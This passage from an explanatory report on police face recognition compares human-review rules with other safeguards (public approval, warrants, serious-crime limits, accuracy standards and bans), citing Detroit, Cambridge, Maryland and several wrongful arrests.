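| Both of two | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| At least two of three | 2.2 | 8.1 |

A majority vote of three reviewers accepts fewer false matches and rejects fewer true ones than a single reviewer, but it accepts more than twice as many false matches as requiring two reviewers to agree. The majority vote also seems to satisfy Article 14(5). Which of these two methods is better depends on who is on the watchlist, and close look-alikes would make both less reliable.

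### Alternatives to relying on review

Other safeguards can replace a review rule or work alongside it:

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prior justification and public approval | Adoption of untested software or untested review | Delay and the expense of testing |
| A warrant or permit for each search | Searches without a good reason; large watchlists | Court time and slower searches |
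| A limit to serious crimes | Wrongful arrests for minor offences | Some minor crimes stay unsolved |
| An accuracy standard | Use of the worst software | Testing and replacing systems |
| A ban | Police mistakes based on matches, and mass scanning | Loss of correct identifications too |

#### Prior justification and public approval

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, ideally through experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

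Under this approach, a police force would have to measure how many false matches its reviewers confirm before it bought the software. None of the review rules described so far requires this. However, Green's proposal would normally rule out police face recognition before this stage, because it also sets "red lines" for unacceptable uses, and Green considers this one of them.

Public approval can create false legitimacy too. In September 2020, Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that police were using racially biased technology against Black residents, but the council still voted to extend the software contract. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* reports that Detroit later adopted an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before police deploy new surveillance technology. A vote makes identifiable politicians responsible for the choice but doesn't improve the accuracy of a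 match.

#### Warrants and limits to serious crimes

An arrest warrant comes too late to control the biometric search, and judges signed warrants in several of the wrongful arrests because police had given them incomplete information. Requiring a permit before the search can give more control, especially if the permit names one person, as in Sweden. Naming one person doesn't work when police are trying to identify an unknown suspect, because they have to search the whole database.

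A warrant also protects privacy in a way that human review cannot. Crootof and colleagues think that recent US Supreme Court decisions may require a warrant when police use face recognition to track somebody's location over time. They ask whether adding a human reviewer would remove the need for a warrant. It should not, because tracking is intrusive even if every match is correct.

Limiting searches to serious crimes would have prevented several of the known mistakes. Detroit's current list of five offences would have ruled out the searches that led police to Robert Williams for theft, Angela Lipps for bank fraud, Alain Osorio over a fraudulent cheque and Trevis Williams for public lewdness. It probably would not have stopped the search that led to Woodruff, because the list includes robbery and carjacking is a form of robbery. Searches for serious crimes still need careful review and independent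 evidence, since an innocent person might spend longer in jail on those charges.

#### Accuracy standards and bans

An accuracy standard would be fairly easy to set because NIST already tests the software. Crootof and colleagues suggest that police should buy a system only if it meets a minimum standard and its developers have tested it with human reviewers. Testing with reviewers matters because good results on mugshots are a poor guide to how officers will handle blurred footage. A standard should also cover false matches, which Virginia's expired 98% requirement did not.

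A ban is the only option that addresses both the errors and the surveillance. It would stop police from searching millions of photographs for the closest look-alike, though some wrongful arrests would continue because witnesses and officers also misidentify people without software. Police would also lose the software's correct identifications. A city's ban may achieve little if its police can act on matches from a neighbouring force, as happened in Fargo.

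Lawmakers can also ban only some uses, as Maryland does with live face recognition in criminal investigations. This ban gives police time to look for other evidence before they approach anyone.
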